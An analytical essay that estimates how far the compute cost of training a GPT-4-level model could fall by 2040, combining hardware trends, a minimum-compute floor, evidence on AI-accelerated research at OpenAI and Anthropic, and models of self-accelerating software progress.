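If the cost of chips for a given amount of computing falls 1.4-fold a year, it falls 305-fold in 17 years. If energy efficiency also improves 207-fold over that period, the combined cost of chips and electricity falls 292-fold. If efficiency instead reaches its limit after a 40-fold improvement, the combined cost still falls about 190-fold. Electricity would dominate the combined cost only if efficiency stopped improving altogether, in which case the combined cost would fall about 10-fold.

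This calculation understates the effect of energy, because the costs of cooling, power equipment and grid connections also rise with the power a data centre uses. A limit on efficiency would also make it harder to build faster chips, which caused most of the past fall in price. The price could still fall if the same chips became cheaper to make, but the long-run trend gives little evidence of how quickly that would happen.

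### A range for 2040

The table extends four rates from 2023 to 2040. The last column shows the probability that energy efficiency would reach the CMOS limit if it had to improve as fast as performance per dollar, with Ho and colleagues' estimate treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Gain by 2040 | OOMs | Chance of reaching the CMOS limit first |
|---|---|---|---|
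| 1.2× a year | 22× | 1.35 | 8% |
| 1.3× a year | 86× | 1.9 | 29% |
| 1.4× a year | 305× | 2.5 | 60% |
| 1.49× a year | 880× | 2.9 | 82% |

The best central estimate is 1.3× a year, or 1.9 OOMs. It matches the long-run record, the gains engineers can already foresee come close to it, and it stays within the central estimate of the physical limit. Growth of 1.2× a year would mean transistors improve slowly, memory stays expensive and chip designers keep most of their margins. Growth of 1.4× a year, or 2.5 OOMs, would require efficiency slightly beyond the central estimate of the physical limit, or chips that are much cheaper to make. Growth of 1.3× a year plus the full 4× gain from 4-bit training would also give 2.5 OOMs.

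Performance per dollar could keep growing by 1.49× a year for 17 years, but this is unlikely because it would take about four times the efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues consider most likely for CMOS. A total gain of 1.35 to 2.5 OOMs by 2040 is more realistic. Performance per dollar already rose by 0.4 OOM between early 2023 and the end of 2025, so it now has to grow by about 1.17×, 1.28× or 1.40× a year to reach a total of 1.35, 1.9 or 2.5 OOMs, respectively.

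## How little compute GPT-4-level training could need

Software gains have a limit too, and extending a constant yearly rate to 2040 soon exceeds it. Reaching GPT-4 level took 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023. If that requirement fell by 3× a year for 17 years, training would need about 1.5×10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about six minutes. At 10× a year, close to the recent rate for matching GPT-4's test score, training would need only 2×10^8 FLOP, less than the 6×10^9 FLOP that a billion-parameter model uses to train on a single token.

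A projection needs a compute floor, the least training compute with which any method could reach GPT-4 level. Nobody has derived one, but training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so we can approach it by estimating how small a model could hold GPT-4's knowledge and skills, and how little text a model could learn them from.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model can compress a skill such as addition because one procedure covers every case, but it can't compress unrelated facts this way. For example, it can't work out by reasoning when Eliot, a town in Maine, was founded, so it has to store the year to answer from memory.

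In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models can store by training them on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They used the accuracy of each model's recall to calculate how many bits it must contain. Well-trained models held about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or design. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

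At 8-bit precision, better methods could raise this figure by at most a factor of 4, or 0.6 OOM. The models still held 2 bits per parameter after the researchers rounded each parameter to an 8-bit number, which can't hold more than 8 bits.

Real models store much less knowledge for their size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026, Pine AI) tested 201 models on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which is typical of an open model with about 620 billion parameters, give or take a factor of three. The smallest model of known size to match it was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion, nearly equalled GPT-4 on the two easiest tiers, but on the fifth, which includes the question about Eliot, it scored 8% to GPT-4's 67%.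 The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so it underrates models that refuse more often.

Low-quality training text may explain much of the gap between 7 billion parameters and several hundred billion. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, after seeing each fact 100 times, stored 20 times fewer useful facts when seven-eighths of the training text was useless. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the shortfall to a factor of 2.

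Li found no clear sign that newer models store facts more efficiently. Scores at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But less than three years of data can't rule out a trend that small, and it would matter over 17 years. If the trend were real, the model needed for a given score would shrink by about 1.3× a year, or roughly 60-fold by 2040.

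LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B matched GPT-4's test score with perhaps 10^23 FLOP, but a typical model of its size would get only about 25% on Li's questions. The minimum training compute needed to match GPT-4's test scores is therefore lower than the minimum needed to match all of its knowledge.

### How much text it takes to learn them

Training must repeat a fact many times before a model stores it efficiently. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, storing 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. To store the same facts, training with 100 exposures needs twice as many parameters but a tenth of the text, so it takes a fifth of the compute.

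Their biographies also give a rough measure of how much text a set of facts requires. The example they print uses 54 words to give a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. Counting the possible answers to each, these details amount to about 48 bits, or roughly 0.7 bits per token. Stating 14 billion bits once would then take about 20 billion tokens, and stating them 100 times would take 2 trillion. At 1 bit per parameter, the model would need 14 billion parameters:

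6 × 14 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.7×10^23 FLOP

That is only about 2 OOMs below GPT-4, and it assumes text with no superfluous content. It is uncertain whether 14 billion bits is the right target. GPT-4 scored only 26% on Li's sixth tier, which includes the founding years of little-known universities and museums, so it hasn't learned every fact in an encyclopedia. But it has learned a lot about computer code and popular culture that textbooks leave out.

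Training compute depends heavily on how many facts the model must learn, because parameters and tokens both grow with that number. Halving the facts cuts the compute by a factor of four, and a model that needs only a tenth of them could be trained with a hundredth of the compute.

Mixtures of experts can reduce the minimum compute further, because only their active parameters count towards training compute, while Li found that their recall depends more on their total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its storage capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. On those figures, a mixture of experts could store the 14 billion bits in 18 billion parameters and use 1.6 billion of them for each token.

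The first combination in the table assumes a model that is as large as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and trains on about as much text as Llama 3.1-405B did. The last two combinations are illustrations, not estimates of what any known method can do.

| What the model holds | Parameters used per token | Tokens | FLOP | OOMs below GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's recall, using current methods | 25 billion | 15 trillion | 2.3×10^24 | 0.9 |
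| 14 billion bits, 100 exposures | 14 billion | 2 trillion | 1.7×10^23 | 2.1 |
| Same, as a mixture of experts | 1.6 billion | 2 trillion | 1.9×10^22 | 3.0 |
| Same, with only 10 exposures | 1.6 billion | 200 billion | 1.9×10^21 | 4.0 |
| Mostly skills, few facts | 1 billion | 10 billion | 6×10^19 | 5.5 |
| Same, with a tenth of both inputs | 100 million | 1 billion | 6×10^17 | 7.5 |

The run with a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens is a useful test of how little compute could be enough. A billion parameters may well suffice, since EXAONE has only slightly more. The token count is far more speculative, because EXAONE probably trained on about a thousand times as many. At 100 exposures per fact, a model could learn only 0.5% of the 14 billion bits from 10 billion tokens. The nanochat run that matched GPT-2 in January 2026 used 4.3×10^19 FLOP, almost as much as this example, so current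 public methods achieve only GPT-2-level performance with about that much compute.

Even the smallest run in the table uses about four times as much compute as the 3× extrapolation leaves in 2040.

### Why human learning doesn't set the floor

Human learning offers another point of comparison. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a person who grows up and becomes an expert in thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, uses about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

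The 10^24 figure can't be a floor for GPT-4-level training, because EXAONE matched GPT-4's test score with about a tenth as much compute. Human abilities are also very different from GPT-4's. Most people know far fewer facts than GPT-4, but they can see, move and learn a new job, and much of the brain's activity supports those abilities. Davidson and Houlden estimate that focusing entirely on relevant material would make human learning at least 3 to 10 times as efficient. They also note that biology restricts the brain in ways that don't apply to software. For example, the brain can't reuse the same weights in different places, as a Transformer does. On the other hand, the 10^24 figure leaves out the head start that evolution gives the brain.

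They also apply the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, counting one per second. According to that law, a much smaller network trained on more data could perform as well using about 3×10^19 FLOP, 4 to 5 OOMs less compute than the brain. That is less than nanochat needed to match GPT-2. A human expert is far more capable than GPT-2, so the brain evidently doesn't follow a scaling law fitted to language models.

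Human learning is better evidence about how much data training needs than about how much compute it needs. If a person can become an expert from something like 10^9 pieces of data, counting each second of experience as one piece, a method that needs only 10^10 tokens is at least conceivable, although a second of experience is not equivalent to a token.

### Search tools and stronger teachers

A model with a search tool doesn't have to store most facts. It still needs enough knowledge to write sensible search queries and detect bad answers, but nobody has measured how much. Li's results suggest that the remaining skills can still be compressed considerably. At a fixed size, open models gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

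Search reduces the compute needed for training but adds time and compute during use, since the model has to wait for each lookup and read the results. The original GPT-4 answered from memory, so a small model with a search tool matches its answers but recalls fewer facts on its own. That difference may not matter to a developer who only wants correct answers.

A stronger model can reduce the number of tokens a student model needs by writing training text that leaves out junk, restates each fact in many ways and shows the reasoning. It can't increase how much a student of a given size can store. In the comments on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent check of Li's method, one reader argues that a distilled model should store about as much as an ordinary model of the same size that has trained for long enough. Distillation therefore lowers the minimum training compute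 mainly by reducing the number of tokens, and much less by reducing the number of parameters.

The floor is meaningless if there is no limit on help from other models, because a developer could copy an existing model's parameters and do no training at all. Davidson and Houlden also suggest that a future AI might write knowledge directly into a program instead of having a model learn it. The estimates here are for a model that starts from random parameters and learns by training, even if another model wrote all its training text.

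### Faster matrix multiplication

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The ordinary method takes about n^3 multiplications for grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

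In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, and the paper formalises the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. If the number of operations were exactly n^2.25, the saving would be a factor of n^0.75, or 1,000 for n = 10,000, a realistic size in a large model. A billion-parameter model uses smaller matrices, with n nearer 2,000, so the factor would be about 300.

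But the number of operations is a constant times n^2.25, and we can't infer the constant from the exponent. A constant of 1,000 would cancel the whole saving at n = 10,000. With a constant of a million, the new method would take fewer operations than the ordinary one only when n exceeded 100 million. A single matrix of that size would have 10^16 entries, thousands of times the number of parameters in the largest open models. This is why programmers don't use the earlier methods with exponents near 2.37.

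The exponent also omits other factors that affect running time. Quanta Magazine (2021) explains that it depends only on the number of multiplications, because the additions become negligible as matrices grow. At realistic sizes, additions take time, and so does moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Chips also have circuits built for the ordinary method. Strassen's method is much more practical than its successors, yet applying it recursively three times would remove only a third of the multiplications, a gain of less than 0.2 OOM before accounting for these factors.

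The new exponent alone therefore doesn't justify lowering the floor. A version with a small constant factor that ran well on real chips would justify it, and could lower the floor by 2 OOMs or more.

### Published limits on software gains

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs after AI becomes able to do all AI research. They assume that training such an AI would take about 10^28 FLOP. Matching the efficiency of human learning accounts for 2 to 6 of those OOMs, and surpassing it accounts for 4 to 10. Forethought's earlier *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates about 13 OOMs, starting from a model trained with 10^29 FLOP.

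These figures are for increasing capability with a fixed amount of compute, not for reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that the limit on reducing compute could be much closer. For example, cutting 10^28 FLOP by 16 OOMs, the top of their range, would leave 10^12 FLOP, enough to train a billion-parameter model on only about 170 tokens.

The figures are mostly guesses, even as estimates of rising capability. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson says he asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, then had others review the results. He agrees that the true uncertainty is wider than the paper's range.

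Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model for forecasting when AI could transform the economy, includes a more relevant limit. It caps how far the compute needed for a given performance can fall from its 2023 level. The cap comes from a poll of Epoch AI staff, with a median of about 5.2 OOMs and an 80% interval from 2.2 to 12. Applied to GPT-4, the median gives a floor of about 1.2×10^20 FLOP. EXAONE has already achieved roughly the 2.2-OOM gain at the bottom of the interval. A 12-OOM gain would leave enough compute to train a billion-parameter model on fewer than 3,000 tokens, which seems implausible.

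The two forecasting models also differ on how progress slows near the limit. Epoch AI uses this formula:

actual gain = cap × (1 − e^(−uncapped gain ÷ cap))

When the uncapped gain reaches a tenth of the cap, the formula reduces it by only 5%, so progress continues at nearly full speed until the last order of magnitude. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research decline steadily and have already halved when software is halfway to the limit in orders of magnitude. A gradual slowdown seems more likely, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

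### A working estimate of the floor

A reasonable central estimate for matching GPT-4's test scores is 10^20 FLOP, or 5.3 OOMs below GPT-4. This is close to both the billion-parameter illustration and Epoch AI's median, but their agreement is weak support because the illustration is an invented example and the median comes from a poll. A range from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP better reflects the uncertainty. The top of that range is only about one OOM below EXAONE's training compute.

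Matching GPT-4's recall without a search tool probably takes more compute, with a minimum closer to 10^22 FLOP. Using much less than that would require models to learn facts from far fewer exposures than they do now.

If GPT-4-level training needs at least 10^20 FLOP, a compute requirement that falls by a constant 3× a year would reach that floor in 2034. At the 8.6× a year measured at GPT-4's test score, it would reach the floor in late 2028. The faster rate therefore has to slow down within a few years unless the floor is much lower than this estimate.

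## Whether AI-driven research will change the rate

The rates so far come from research done almost entirely by people. By late 2026, AI systems were writing code and running experiments at the largest AI companies. If these systems speed up research, software gains could arrive faster than past trends suggest. Several measurements from 2026 show faster progress, though none of them isolates a software gain. For GPT-4-level training, faster research could bring the savings sooner, but it can't reduce the compute needed below the compute floor.

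### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under other ways of fitting the trend, the later decline is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report by the Swedish news site Techkoll.

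Before the break, the curve was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and that the steep fall starts with GPT-5.3. Some of this contrast may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small.

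*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says that OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply the accumulated research and use much more compute at the same time. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

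If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope since February. Assuming the steep stretch lasted about seven months, OpenAI's loss has fallen by roughly 0.04 a year since GPT-3.5, a little under twice the slower rate. Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

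### Why loss doesn't give the software gain

To turn a fall in loss into a software gain, an analyst needs to know how much of the loss is unavoidable and how much compute each model took, and the loss curve shows neither. With the earlier example scaling exponent of −0.05, cutting the loss by 0.156 has the same effect as using about 30 times as much compute if the model starts 1.0 above the unavoidable minimum, but about 1,800 times as much if it starts 0.5 above. The analyst would then have to divide by the growth in actual compute to get the software gain.

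For the same reason, a flat curve doesn't mean that software didn't improve. If GPT-5.2's pretraining took a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, the near tie between them would mean a hundredfold software gain. If OpenAI published the compute for both models, comparing them would give an excellent measurement of catch-up progress.

Loss also doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement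 learning at all. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capability scores but left loss almost unchanged.

Capability scores show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR checked the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, and a similar index of its own. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the intermediate steps of a reasoning model. Test scores would have risen steadily if OpenAI improved reasoning while loss was flat, then improved pretraining once loss began to fall.

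The projected gain could depend on whether GPT-4 level is defined by loss or by test scores. A new pretraining method might greatly reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4's loss but have much less effect on the compute needed to match its test scores, which reasoning training had already reduced.

### Anthropic's faster progress

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team also studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

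The public part of the evidence is a line fitted to Anthropic's version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9× for the acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Estimates using other methods ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×. Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4× when METR included other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×.

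METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's contribution, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

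The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In a comment posted after METR's report to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short pieces, the blogger notes that the industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI accounted for almost all of that speed-up. Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best scores should now be rising at four times their original pace, but they aren't.

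Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. The best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. This suggests that a new training method can double the pace without much help from AI-driven research. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

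Both explanations could be partly right. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, when nostalgebraist's break occurs. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, dprkay, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace, fitted the data quite well. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report called it a major factor.

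Even if progress on tests exactly doubled, the software gain would not have doubled, because compute also raises scores. Suppose compute and software had each been adding 0.6 OOM a year. If scores now rise twice as fast while compute still adds 0.6 OOM a year, software must be adding 1.8 OOMs, three times as much as before. But training aimed at the tests would also raise scores, without any general improvement in software. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to train with its old and new methods at a fixed budget, as in Davidson's correction.

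### When AI might do the research alone

AI systems still do some parts of research much better than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting several hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as agent use, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

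OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Independent forecasts vary by several years. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. After METR's report on Anthropic, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's internal data and forecast that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would lead research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's forecast and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

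The outcome in 2026 is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. But Todd extrapolates from a short trend to cover the hardest part of the work. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own, according to EconoTimes. Even Kwa's date is eight years before 2040, so full automation by 2040 looks more likely than not.

### How research could accelerate itself

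If AI does all the research, better software means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

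With full automation, research effort is the compute available for running AI researchers, c, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, so E = c × A. Substituting that into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. If r is below 1, each improvement slows later progress. When r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite in a finite time, so it must stop applying before then.

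The acceleration is fairly gentle when r is near 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and a tenfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by 26%. After 5 OOMs of improvement, progress would be about three times as fast as at the start. With the two values swapped, r is 0.83, and progress after 5 OOMs would be about a third as fast as at the start.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past software gains with the effort that produced them. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas must cancel the benefit of extra effort, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. This makes r the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every two years, r is 0.5.

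The best data comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change, which gives a record of research effort, and measure how much each accepted change strengthens the program. Epoch AI converted the gains in strength into equivalent computing time and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains quite possible.

For four other kinds of software, including image recognition, Epoch AI had data only on the average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing research. The central estimates of r were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Some of this data measures the efficiency of training, whereas the equation uses the efficiency of running AI researchers. Epoch AI concludes that returns above 1 are very plausible for software, but that the evidence for an explosion driven by software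 alone isn't strong.

### Limits on automated research

The equation treats research as pure thought, but researchers also have to train models to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the problem in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that compute for experiments and labour both start at 1. If the elasticity is one half and the two count equally, then:

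research effort = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour)

A hundredfold increase in labour with the same compute would raise effort only from 1 to 1.98, and even unlimited labour could at most double it. If the elasticity were 2 instead, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort about 30-fold. The effect of automation therefore depends heavily on whether a large AI workforce can learn more from each experiment or learn from much smaller ones.

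Research is also hard to divide among many workers. Some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones, and large groups tend to duplicate work. The exponent λ represents this effect. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers working at once make progress only ten times as fast. AI researchers might share results better than people do, but they still have to wait for the results of one experiment before starting another that depends on them.

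Past gains may also overstate r because some of them depended on growing compute. Forethought calculates that a developer with a fixed compute budget got only about half the gain, in OOMs, seen when compute was rising. Halving r in the same way would cut an r of 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller.

In METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider these limits along with shortages of data and of compute for running AI. They call the evidence for each one less than overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much an improvement in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress.

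### Earlier savings with the same floor

The projection for GPT-4-level training is less sensitive to these questions than a forecast of the frontier. The working estimate of the floor for matching GPT-4's test scores is 10^20 FLOP, 5.3 OOMs below the original run. If the compute requirement falls by 3× a year until the end of 2026 and by 9× a year after that (twice as fast in OOMs), it reaches the floor in 2030, rather than in 2034 as it would at a constant 3× a year. The total saving in 2040 is 5.3 OOMs in both cases.

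Even an extreme acceleration of AI research would add little to the compute gains at GPT-4 level. If full automation produced 6 OOMs of general software progress in its first year, at most 3 of them could reduce the compute needed for GPT-4 level, and the rest could only make models more capable. This is because LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B had already matched GPT-4's test score with about 10^23 FLOP in 2025.

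Any average rate above about 2× a year from 2023 reaches the estimated floor of 10^20 FLOP by 2040. If the floor is really 10^18 FLOP, the required average rises to 2.7× a year. AI-driven research would therefore change the 2040 total mainly if ordinary progress were going to be slower than the required rate. Because it makes reaching the floor more likely, the uncertainty about the floor, two orders of magnitude in each direction, matters more than the date of automation. Automated researchers might find a method that shows the floor estimate was too high, but they couldn't beat the true minimum.

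The date when AI research is automated matters more for how capable a GPT-4-sized training run could become than for how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Because the run's capability has no fixed target, faster research could keep increasing it for much longer.

### Reasons progress could slow

Part of the 2026 acceleration came from increases that can't continue for long. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of usage was spending $7,500 a day on AI agents by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Four more doublings would bring that to $120,000 a day. dprkay assumes that the real cost to OpenAI could be a tenth of the listed price, but even then OpenAI could afford only a few doublings. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may also already be too large to double again.

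Frontier developers could run short of useful new text, which METR's researchers list as a possible bottleneck. This would slow progress less at GPT-4 level than at the frontier, because a more efficient method for reaching a fixed ability needs less text, and stronger models can write much of it.

Experiments at the frontier also get more expensive as models grow, especially when an improvement appears only at large scale. But experiments at GPT-4 level get cheaper as the compute needed to reach that level falls. At the earlier price of 4.7×10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $210,000 and one of 10^22 FLOP about $21,000. Udinmwen reports that some researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Once GPT-4-level training takes 10^22 FLOP, testing a new method at full scale will cost no more than one day of coding agents at the top of that range.

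Companies might also slow down deliberately. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal for common limits, which developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would apply to the most capable models, so they wouldn't directly stop anyone from training a GPT-4-level model with less compute. They could still delay the stronger models that supply training text for smaller ones. However, Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies might use the delay to find better training methods, which would increase the software gain.

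The most specific reason to expect a slowdown is that as training gets cheaper, there is less money to save by improving it. When reaching GPT-4 level costs $42 million, cutting that cost tenfold saves almost $38 million. At 10^21 FLOP, the whole run costs about $2,100, which is less than an engineer's pay for a few days of work on improving it. Companies will mostly use better methods to make stronger models of the same size, and perhaps nobody will try to find out how little compute GPT-4 level requires.

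This would slow progress but not stop it, because many methods developed for stronger models also work for weaker ones. People also optimise old capabilities for fun or to teach others. Karpathy and the contributors to nanochat were still cutting the cost of training a GPT-2-level model seven years after GPT-2's release, and some of their improvements came from an autonomous AI system. If such systems become cheap enough, engineers will no longer need to spend days finding each small saving.

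## Calculating a range for 2040

Under central assumptions, the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls by about 7 OOMs between 2023 and 2040. A slow case gives about 4.5 OOMs and a fast case 8 to 9.5. These totals follow from five inputs: the software gain by the end of 2026, its yearly rate from then on, how quickly that rate fades, the compute floor and the hardware gain. Anyone who prefers a different value for one of them can substitute it and repeat the calculation:

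software OOMs = gain so far + further gain, but never more than the distance to the floor
total OOMs = software OOMs + hardware OOMs

### Fixing the capability and its test

The projection needs scores for both GPT-4 and much later models on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a practical choice because Epoch AI lists the scores next to its estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126, with an interval from 121.5 to 134, and the June 2023 version a score of 122.

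These differences are large when converted into compute. GPT-5 scores 150, and a tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 6 to 12 points, a quarter to a half of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4's interval is 12.5 points wide, so the target alone is uncertain by 1 to 2 OOMs. Using the June version would lower the target by 4 points and make the software gain look about half an OOM larger. Either version is suitable if every later comparison uses the same one.

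The floor also depends on which test is used. The cases below use the estimated floor for matching GPT-4's test scores, which is 5.3 OOMs below GPT-4's training compute. Cases based on matching GPT-4's recall would use the higher floor of about 10^22 FLOP and a smaller gain so far.

### The gain by late 2026

Individual training runs have already shown a software gain of about 2 OOMs. In MIRI's data, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score on another index fell about 150-fold (2.2 OOMs) by July 2025. Magic, a small company that trains models for coding and AI research, reported newer evidence in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Its run of 1.58×10^23 FLOP roughly matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, at predicting private code and recent research papers. The run used 2.1 OOMs less compute than GPT-4's training, and the model it matched was well above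 GPT-4 level. Epoch AI gives the finished DeepSeek-V4-Pro an ECI score of 150.

A good base model still needs further training. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of competition math problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Magic also gives low priority to facts about notable people, local news and sport, so its model may know less about them than GPT-4 does.

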